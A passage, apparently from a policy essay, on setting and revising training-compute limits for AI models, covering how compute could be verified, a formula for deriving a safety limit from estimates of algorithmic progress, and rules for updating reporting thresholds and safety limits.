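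Utilisation is the easiest figure to manipulate. A developer that claims 20% instead of 40% halves the hardware-based estimate of its compute, and an outsider can't easily disprove the claim. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who reveal that a count is false. Better algorithms could also explain unusual performance, so it is a reason to ask questions but not proof of cheating. The European Commission can demand information from developers, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

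Cloud companies can provide a second set of records. To bill customers, they already track which chips each one rents and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable now, but each company sees only its own customers, and many of the largest AI developers have their own data centres. A customer can also split a run between several providers. Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether EU law lets regulators demand this data.

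Cloud companies can sometimes tell what their customers are doing without looking at their data. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to classify, since part of it looks like ordinary use of a model. Electricity readings can show that a large cluster is running, but not whether it is training an AI or simulating the climate.

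The most direct check would be to count operations on the chip. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. These processors could combine their records to confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also stop a run that exceeded a limit. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but several technical problems remain. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years before they are common enough to be useful. If chipmakers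 had started in December 2026, the controls would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests using spot checks. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would record the whole training process, including the data and settings, and inspectors would check that repeating the training would produce the saved copies. They would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If an illegal run used 1% of a developer's chips and left a trace on each of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

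Shavit's method covers only training. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. He also notes that companies have already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his method needs, and that governments may not be able to find them all.

The number of missing chips determines how low a limit can be before people can break it in secret. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about a month to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 80 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

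## Deriving the number and its safety margin

Once a maintainer has chosen a threat model and a counting rule, it can derive a limit from an estimate of where the danger begins. The formula below is an illustration, not a published standard. Like Lenstra and Verheul's method for key lengths, it projects a starting estimate forward in time:

T = D / (u × p × gᵗ)

- T is the limit to publish, in FLOP of training compute.
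- D is the training compute at which the maintainer estimates that the danger begins, with the methods available on the day of publication. (In the earlier formula 6ND, D stood for training data.)
- u allows for the estimate of D being too high.
- p allows for improvements that people make to a model after its developer has finished it.
- g is the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability each year.
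- t is the number of years for which the limit has to hold.

Suppose the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, u and p are both 10, and the limit has to hold for 18 months. If g is 3, the limit is:

10²⁷ ÷ (10 × 10 × 3¹·⁵) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If g is 60, it is much lower:

10²⁷ ÷ (10 × 10 × 60¹·⁵) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP

The safety margin, D divided by T, is about 520 in the first case and 46,000 in the second. The first limit is only about twice the cap in the MIRI draft, so someone who takes Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP as the danger point, as this calculation does, could still recommend a limit close to MIRI's. The second limit would be almost impossible to enforce, because sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could reach it in about two weeks.

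### How long the limit has to hold

Shortening t makes a large difference when progress is fast. With g at 60 and a limit that has to hold for only four months, the result is:

10²⁷ ÷ (10 × 10 × 60^(1/3)) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is higher than the 18-month limit under the slowest rate of progress. A wrong estimate of g would pose much less risk if the maintainer could revise its number three times a year.

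Frequent revision only helps with models that someone can still control. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it or restrict its use when new methods make it dangerous. If the company has published the weights, people keep their copies and can apply each new fine-tuning method or reasoning technique as it appears. Lowering the limit later stops new training runs but doesn't affect a model that was legal when it was trained. For a model with published weights, t may therefore have to cover all the years in which people could still use and improve it.

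Over five years, the formula gives 4.1 × 10²² FLOP if g is 3. If g is 60, it gives 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single A100 could perform in 41 seconds. Using the full value of g for a model's whole life is probably too strict, because better pre-training methods don't improve existing weights. A maintainer could use the full rate up to the next revision and a slower one after that, but would need to know how fast post-training methods alone improve.

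### How fast the required compute falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known estimate of g. The study used test results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023 to fit a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as enlarging the model and its training data by fixed percentages. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Required compute therefore fell by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year, usually quoted as 3. The study covers only pre-training.

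Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, and assumed that capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained each family at several sizes with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

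exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, because the calculation attributes more of the progress to algorithms when extra compute seems to help less. Including statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Scher, who is also listed first on the draft treaty. Scher traced how the smallest training run to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× per year and a weighted average was nearly 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

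*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10 per year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI is a research organisation whose staff worked on both of Ho's studies. The last column of the table shows the limit each estimate would produce with D at 10²⁷ FLOP, u and p at 10, and t at 18 months.

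| Estimate | What it covers | g per year | Range | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–5.3 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MIRI, overall view | Catching up with earlier models | 20 | 2–200 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
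| MIRI, weighted average | Same | 60 | None given | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP |

Several other estimates are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 figure alongside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 based on the falling price of running open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one figure is for pre-training and another is for running a finished model.

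### Why the estimates disagree

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 study because a student model's training compute doesn't include its teacher's, but Scher included them, arguing that developers will keep using existing models to help train new ones. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute at inference.

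Catch-up estimates are also sensitive to single models. At an index score of 45, Scher's method produced a rate of about 30,000-fold per year, because xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. Removing Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. One critic replied that newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks. But when the two compared forecasts for the following year, the critic expected the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model to fall 13-fold, and Scher expected 20-fold.

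Better algorithms alone could hardly explain rates this high. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Much of the improvement probably came from better training data.

Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models, and finds that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These experiments used tiny models, and applying the results to 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating by at least five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, part of the measured progress came from building bigger models with a few good ideas, and a cap on compute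 would slow that progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this argument, but adds that researchers without more compute might look for methods that suit small training runs, so a maintainer can't count on the slowdown.

The right rate for a limit depends on whether anyone has already built a model with the dangerous capability. If someone has, others can distil it or copy the approach, so the catch-up rate applies. If D is far above anything trained so far, there is no such model to distil or copy, and an estimate that excludes distillation is more suitable. The MIRI draft treaty assumed a rate of 3, so its threefold buffer below DeepSeek-V3 would last a year. At Scher's later estimate of 20, the buffer would last between four and five months.

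The formula also treats g as constant, which would be wrong if AI systems started to speed up AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published estimates. In 49% of them, progress kept accelerating without any more chips or researchers, though Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected the outcome more than all the other inputs combined. Globaïa reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic in October 2026 and judged the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to estimate g.

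### Improving a finished model

Researchers usually express post-training gains as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. In estimates that Epoch AI collected, individual techniques were usually equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 30. The training that produced the first reasoning models was equivalent to a factor of about 10 on tests of graduate-level science and mathematics.

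If a maintainer had set p at 10 before those models appeared, one technique would have used up the whole allowance. Two techniques worth a factor of 5 each are also worth 25 together if they don't overlap, so a p of 10 is not especially cautious. But these gains were measured on benchmarks, and the same technique might do much less for someone trying to follow a laboratory procedure.

A limit on published weights would have to account for the annual rate of post-training progress, which is even less certain. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to measure a trend. Its collection includes one annual figure, a factor of 3, from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls this figure an informal estimate and doesn't explain how it was reached.

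Maintainers also have to avoid counting the same gain twice. Epoch AI's and Scher's values of g already include the post-training methods that developers apply to new models. If a maintainer uses one of these values, p should cover only the gains that other people can add after the developer has finished. If g already included all of a tenfold p, the limit would be ten times too low.

### Where the danger begins

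D has the weakest evidence of any input, and an error in D changes the limit by the same factor. If the estimate of D is ten times too high, T is also ten times too high.

The most direct way to estimate it would be to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, test each one for the dangerous capability, and extend the trend to the level in the threat model. The 2025 scale from Ho and colleagues shows how uncertain the last step would be. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap of 1.05. Suppose the danger began one more gap of that size above the largest model tested. With the average value of k, a developer relying on compute alone would need about 500 times as much of it:

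exp(1.05 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 500

The answer is 190 with the value from LLaMA 2 and 6,300 with the value from LLaMA 3.1, so D would be uncertain by a factor of 33 even if everyone agreed on how capable a dangerous model is.

This method also needs a compute figure for every model tested, and developers often don't publish one. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 because there was no good estimate of its compute. Even for the largest models, outsiders are mostly guessing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the biggest training runs have "likely" exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute for such models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer's largest training run would grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months.

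Open models have better-documented compute, and their results suggest that 10²⁷ FLOP is too high a danger point for some threats. gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 took only 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and came close to OpenAI's best closed model on laboratory knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reached the highest score that Scher tracked on the general index. These results don't show that the models are dangerous, but they suggest that if a frontier model proved dangerous because of what it knows, a much smaller run might soon produce the same danger.

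D also depends on who trains the model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed about as well. A maintainer has to base D on the most efficient developer, even if that developer's methods are private.

Another possible source of evidence is that large models have not caused a catastrophe so far. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. If we treat 100 harmless models as independent trials, the chance of catastrophe could still be 3% per model, because at that rate all 100 would turn out harmless about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). We would need about 30,000 harmless models to show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000. Many of the existing models also had safeguards or restricted access, so their record doesn't show what would happen without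 those protections.

### Combining the uncertainties

If a maintainer picks a cautious value for every input and multiplies them, the result is far more cautious than any single choice, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The maintainer could instead give each input a range and calculate the probability that a proposed limit is too high.

Suppose experts are 80% confident in each of the following ranges:

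- D is between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP, with a middle value of 10²⁷.
- p is between 5 and 20, with a middle value of 10.
- g is between 2 and 50, with a middle value of 10, as Epoch AI estimates.

The range for D replaces u. Over 18 months, the middle values give a limit of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which has an even chance of being too high. Multiplying the most cautious values from all the ranges gives 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a limit of about 10²³ FLOP, seven times the most cautious figure, has a 10% chance of being too high.

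A 10% chance of error is high when an error could lead to catastrophe. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would require lowering the limit to about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than one A100 can perform in a week. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the extreme tails of distributions that are mostly guesses. But a result this low does mean that, with evidence this uncertain, no limit can be both useful and almost certain to be safe.

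### Does compute track risk well enough?

Some critics would reject the calculation because they doubt that compute is a good guide to risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because developers often train small models for longer, but smaller models are becoming more capable through better data, fine-tuning and inference methods.

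Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already occur in models far below both thresholds. She prefers a threshold that is adjusted each year based on the models being released and combined with other measures of risk.

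Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure, but reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. They see a threshold as a first filter, which only has to pick out models worth testing. They would also let regulators base precautionary measures on compute, as long as regulators can remove those measures if they prove unnecessary.

This defence works for reporting thresholds but gives little support to a safety limit. If a precautionary ban on larger models were unnecessary, regulators would struggle to find out, because they would have no larger model to test. Smaller models or a few supervised exceptions could provide some evidence, though the exceptions would carry the risk that the limit was meant to prevent.

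Hooker's examples also affect the two kinds of rule differently. Falcon 180B shows that a lot of compute can produce a weak model, which makes a safety limit stricter than necessary but not unsafe. Llama-3 8B is the greater problem because it shows that a small run can produce a capable model. A safety limit works only if the strongest model anyone can train below it is safe, even if compute predicts the average model's ability well.

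Compute does restrict that strongest model at any given moment, since a developer with fixed methods gets a weaker model from a smaller run. How long the restriction lasts depends on g. Over four months, values of g from 3 to 60 reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 to 3.9, which a safety margin can easily cover. Over five years, the same values give factors from 243 to almost 800 million. The case for a safety limit is therefore reasonable over a few months but very weak over several years. Hooker's moving threshold wouldn't solve this, because a limit that rose as developers built larger models would no longer restrict anyone.

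### Too low or too high

If a limit is too low, people lose the benefits of the models it forbids. A limit of 10²³ FLOP, for example, would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which used 33 times as much. Low limits are also harder to enforce, because inspectors have to find smaller clusters. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months, and he acknowledges that other countries may find such restrictions hard to verify.

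If a limit is too high, someone may build a model that no government can reliably get rid of. Barnett warns that governments would then have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it.

The two errors can be compared with a simple calculation. A stricter limit is worth having if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the damage, is greater than the value of the models given up. Suppose the stricter limit costs $200 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion:

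$200 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.2%

The limit is worthwhile if it lowers the annual risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, so someone who expects a reduction of 1 point would support it and someone who expects 0.01 would not. There is no agreed figure for the damage from human extinction, and people who set that figure extremely high will accept almost any cost to reduce the risk.

A limit that is too low is usually easier to correct than one that is too high. Governments can raise it, and developers can then build the models they had to postpone, whereas lowering a limit doesn't remove a dangerous model that already exists. This is a good reason to lean towards a lower number, but some of the harm from delay is permanent too. If a forbidden model would have helped to find a treatment, raising the limit later won't help patients who have died in the meantime.

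## When to revise a limit and in which direction

A compute limit starts to go out of date as soon as its maintainer publishes it. Better training methods make the models below it more capable, while new test results or stronger defences may mean that it is stricter than it needs to be. Compute limits may therefore have to move either way, whereas cryptographers almost always revise recommended key lengths upwards. A reporting threshold sometimes has to rise while a safety limit falls.

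### What pushes a number down or up

Algorithmic progress is the main reason to lower a safety limit. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, the limit has to fall to a third of its value to keep forbidding the same models. Heim and Koessler think a threshold might need to fall as fast as algorithms improve, but no faster, because society can meanwhile get better at coping with a given level of capability. That holds only if attackers don't get stronger too.

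Attackers can become more capable without spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, the group with $50,000 in the earlier threat model could buy nine times as much use of an equally good model a year later.

More people also gain access to strong models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. For cyberattacks, the case for a higher limit on hosted models might therefore hold for only about half a year, until attackers can download a similar model.

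Evidence that models are harmless is a reason to raise a limit. Heim and Koessler expect precautionary thresholds to rise as knowledge improves, because regulators currently cover many models that may turn out not to be dangerous. But the evidence has to be about the threat the limit is meant to address. Polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5. This counts against a broad wave of attacks on individuals, but a poll can't detect a rare attack on a power grid or a biological weapon in preparation.

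Stronger defences and better alignment methods justify a higher limit only for the threats they reduce. If researchers could reliably check which goals a system had learned, the limit for misalignment could rise. The limit for biological misuse would stay the same, because a model that follows instructions can still help someone carry out a biological attack. In the earlier illustration, the limit was 10²⁵ FLOP for misuse and 10²⁴ FLOP for misalignment. A single limit covering both threats would therefore rise from 10²⁴ to only 10²⁵ FLOP, even if misalignment were completely solved.

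As compute gets cheaper, smaller firms can afford training runs above a fixed threshold. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million at the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute every year, the same run costs about $3.2 million three years later. Regulators may want to raise a reporting threshold to spare these firms, but a lower price does not make the models safer, and Heim and Koessler warn that raising the threshold means society accepts more risk. They suspect that the two issues are confused in EU law, which requires the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when updating its threshold.

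| Change | Safety limit | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | Down | Down to catch the same capabilities, or up to spare smaller developers |
| Better post-training | Down | Down |
| More or stronger attackers | Down | Down |
| Cheaper compute | No direct effect, but harder to enforce | Up |
| Good evidence that models near the number are harmless | Up | Up |
| Stronger defences | Up, for the threats they reduce | Up |
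| Better alignment methods | Up, for misaligned systems | Up, once tests confirm that they work |

### When a threshold rises and a limit falls

More efficient training can justify raising or lowering a reporting threshold, depending on its purpose. The EU's threshold has to rise with the largest training runs to keep identifying the most advanced models. A safety limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so that it forbids the same level of danger each year.

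Suppose an authority has a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a safety limit of 10²⁷. During the year, it tests dozens of models slightly above 10²⁵ and finds nothing alarming, while its staff fall behind on the larger ones. The authority can reasonably raise the reporting threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ so that staff can concentrate on models they understand less well. If training also becomes three times as efficient that year, it is also reasonable to lower the safety limit to 3.3 × 10²⁶ so that the dangerous capability stays out of reach.

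The authority can't keep making these changes for long. If it repeated them the next year, the reporting threshold would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ and the safety limit 1.1 × 10²⁶. Developers would then never have to report a legal run, and the authority would have no warning that anyone was approaching the limit. A reporting threshold therefore has to stay well below any safety limit, however many models it then covers.

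### How many models are in scope

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Its researchers checked recent releases, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models, and estimated compute from model size and data or from hardware records where they could. They rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For some other models, they estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on models with known compute. They could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two models had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶.

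Forecasters expect the number of models above fixed compute thresholds to grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In April 2025, they estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals).

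Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. It combined forecasts of investment, chip prices and the length of training runs with the historical spread of model sizes. The figure for 2030 would be about 60 if investment stalled and more than 500 if it boomed. The projections also depend on Epoch AI's counting rules, which treat DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model and leave out models that are not prominent or publicly known. Neither the count nor the projections allow for regulation changing what developers build.

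These forecasts give a regulator a practical reason to raise a reporting threshold, since testing 200 models thoroughly takes far more staff than testing ten. They are not a reason to raise a safety limit, which matters more when 200 companies can train a dangerous model than when only two can.

### Review dates and published formulas

The simplest revision rule is to review the limit on a fixed schedule. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change, and more often if progress speeds up. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it grows about 1.5-fold in two months, which a safety margin can absorb. With annual reviews, the limit would be up to ten times too high just before each revision.

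A review can also end without a decision. The EU's threshold is based on technology from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A safety limit that stays in place whenever its maintainer fails to act becomes more permissive each month.

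Reviewers also need the power to change what the limit counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, points out that early rules focused on pre-training compute, but reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have since become more important. A reviewer who could change only the size of the limit would have to keep adjusting it to make up for a poor measure.

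If the maintainer publishes a formula for the limit, revisions don't have to wait for a meeting. Lenstra and Verheul used a formula for key lengths, and a maintainer could similarly divide a compute limit by three each year. Developers could then calculate the limit for any future date. But if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years, and if efficiency only doubled each year, it would be about three times too low. A sudden discovery could also make the limit wrong, and nobody could correct it without the authority to override the formula.

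*Compute Thresholds*, a 2023 proposal, sets two thresholds for training runs. Government or international inspectors must watch any run above the lower threshold and can pause it, while runs above the higher one are forbidden by default. Both thresholds rise slightly every day. If someone discovers a more efficient way to train models, an international board of experts can quickly vote to lower the thresholds.

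The daily increase is meant to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. A limit that rises by 0.19% a day doubles in a year, so developers can build slightly larger models and inspectors can examine each one before the next increase. If governments froze the limit for a year and then doubled it overnight, developers could make the whole jump at once.

The weakness is that the limit rises unless the board acts. If the limit doubles in a year and training becomes three times as efficient, the strongest legal model will have six times as much effective compute. The board has to notice the discoveries behind that threefold gain, and companies may keep them secret. The limit would also keep rising if the board were deadlocked. It would be safer to allow each increase only after inspectors report that the previous one caused no problems.

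### Adjusting for efficiency or the largest run

An efficiency-adjusted threshold applies to effective compute, so under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer whose methods are four times as efficient as the baseline can use only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This would work well if everyone knew the factor of four before training started. The developer can forecast it from small runs, but some methods save more compute in large runs, so its forecast could be too low. A developer that persuaded the regulator its factor was only two could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the intended amount. Checking the claim requires access to the developer's methods, and Heim and Koessler warn that publishing the results could reveal a company's progress to its competitors and intensify the race between them. They think a standard set of benchmarks might eventually make effective compute as useful as GDP per person is for comparing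 economies. For now, a regulator could use effective compute to choose which runs to investigate, but shouldn't rely on it to judge whether they are safe.

The threshold could also be defined relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold like this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so regulators would have a fairly steady workload. This makes it attractive for reporting but unsuitable as a safety limit, because the biggest developer could raise everyone's limit by training a bigger model.

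The table shows how far apart two plausible rules can move in three years. The formula starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and is divided by three each year. The relative threshold starts at a tenth of the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then rises fivefold a year, on the assumption that the largest run keeps growing as fast as it has since 2020.

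| Date | 10²⁵ FLOP, divided by three each year | One tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| December 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| December 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| December 2029 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |

The gap between the two numbers grows from a factor of five to a factor of about 17,000. If training really becomes three times as efficient each year, the formula keeps the strongest legal model at the same level, but enforcement becomes much harder. A thousand hidden H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need almost ten months to reach the starting limit, but only 11 days to reach the final one.

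The relative threshold would end up above Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. After three years of improvements in methods, a model at the relative threshold would be as capable as one trained with 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP using the methods of December 2026. A regulator using this rule would therefore need a separate way to monitor models below the threshold, because many of them would be much stronger than any model that existed when the rule began.

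The relative threshold also depends on what outsiders know about a single model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and still had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026. Perhaps nobody had trained a larger model, or a developer had trained one and kept its size secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. One company that uses a lot of compute inefficiently can therefore raise the threshold until more capable models fall below it.

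Even the growth rate is uncertain. According to Epoch AI (2026), the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the largest runs have grown. Developers can make up the difference for a while by using more of their chips for one run or training for longer. If the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, the relative threshold would reach 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years, an eighth of the figure in the table.

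Regulators could instead cover every model that performs at least as well as the best model did a year earlier. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI this way, but admit that the number of models in scope would change with the pace of progress. If progress slowed, few models would qualify because last year's best score would be close to the current record, whereas many would qualify if progress accelerated.

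### Triggers and expiry dates

A maintainer can also announce in advance which events will change the limit. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that each audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, and that a major release or a serious incident trigger a new review. For a compute limit, the trigger might be novices using a downloadable model to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles weapons work. The limit would then fall to a tenth of the compute used to train that model.

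By the time this happens, the model already exists and anyone may have downloaded it, so the trigger has to be set at a lower level of capability. In the earlier example of a twenty-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task only 12% of the time. A trigger set at that point would give more warning than one set at regular success.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and may delay a result that would restrict them. Incidents are harder to hide, but may have little to do with compute. A small, badly protected model could cause a serious accident that a lower training limit would not have prevented. A year without incidents is also poor evidence that a higher limit would be safe.

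An expiry date is meant to make someone reconsider a compute limit, but the maintainer has to specify what happens if nobody does. When a recommended cryptographic key length expires, users have to switch to something stronger, but if a compute limit expired with no replacement, developers could train models of any size. The maintainer could avoid this by publishing a lower fallback, for example a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for six months that falls to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP unless someone renews it.

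The fallback reverses the usual effect of delay, because developers who want the higher limit now have a reason to supply evidence on time. However, a maintainer with too little money or staff could block legitimate projects. If this happened often, officials might start renewing the limit automatically, which would make the expiry date pointless.

The best way to revise a safety limit is probably to use a formula that lowers it by default, correct the formula in reviews every two months, and set triggers for emergencies. Raising the limit should require positive evidence. A reporting threshold can follow the largest run, as long as it stays well below the safety limit.

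### Does a limit slow the progress that erodes it?

Researchers need compute to develop better training methods, so a low enough limit might slow algorithmic progress and so need revising less often. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations. All of them had contributed to two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or to the models they were based on. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware.

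Many important ideas needed very little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, about 1/250 of the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty requires approval for a training run. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

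Barnett then found that a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than any safety limit proposed so far. They apply to all the experiments behind an innovation combined, so a cap of the same size on each training run would rule out even fewer innovations.

Suppose each innovation contributed equally, and a cap that ruled out half of them also halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency would then grow 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and a tenfold safety margin would last a little over four years instead of two. This is only an illustration, because Barnett did not measure how much each innovation improved efficiency.

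His estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. But researchers with less compute would probably have designed experiments that needed less. He also studied only pre-training methods in open models, and closed companies may rely on research that uses more compute.

Compute caps might slow progress more in future. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the median requirement would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and capping each research group's total compute at that level might start to slow progress. But the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies to individual runs, so researchers could still run several smaller experiments. Barnett concludes that caps would have to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions. A maintainer should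 therefore not assume slower progress just because it has published a limit.

### Models that already exist

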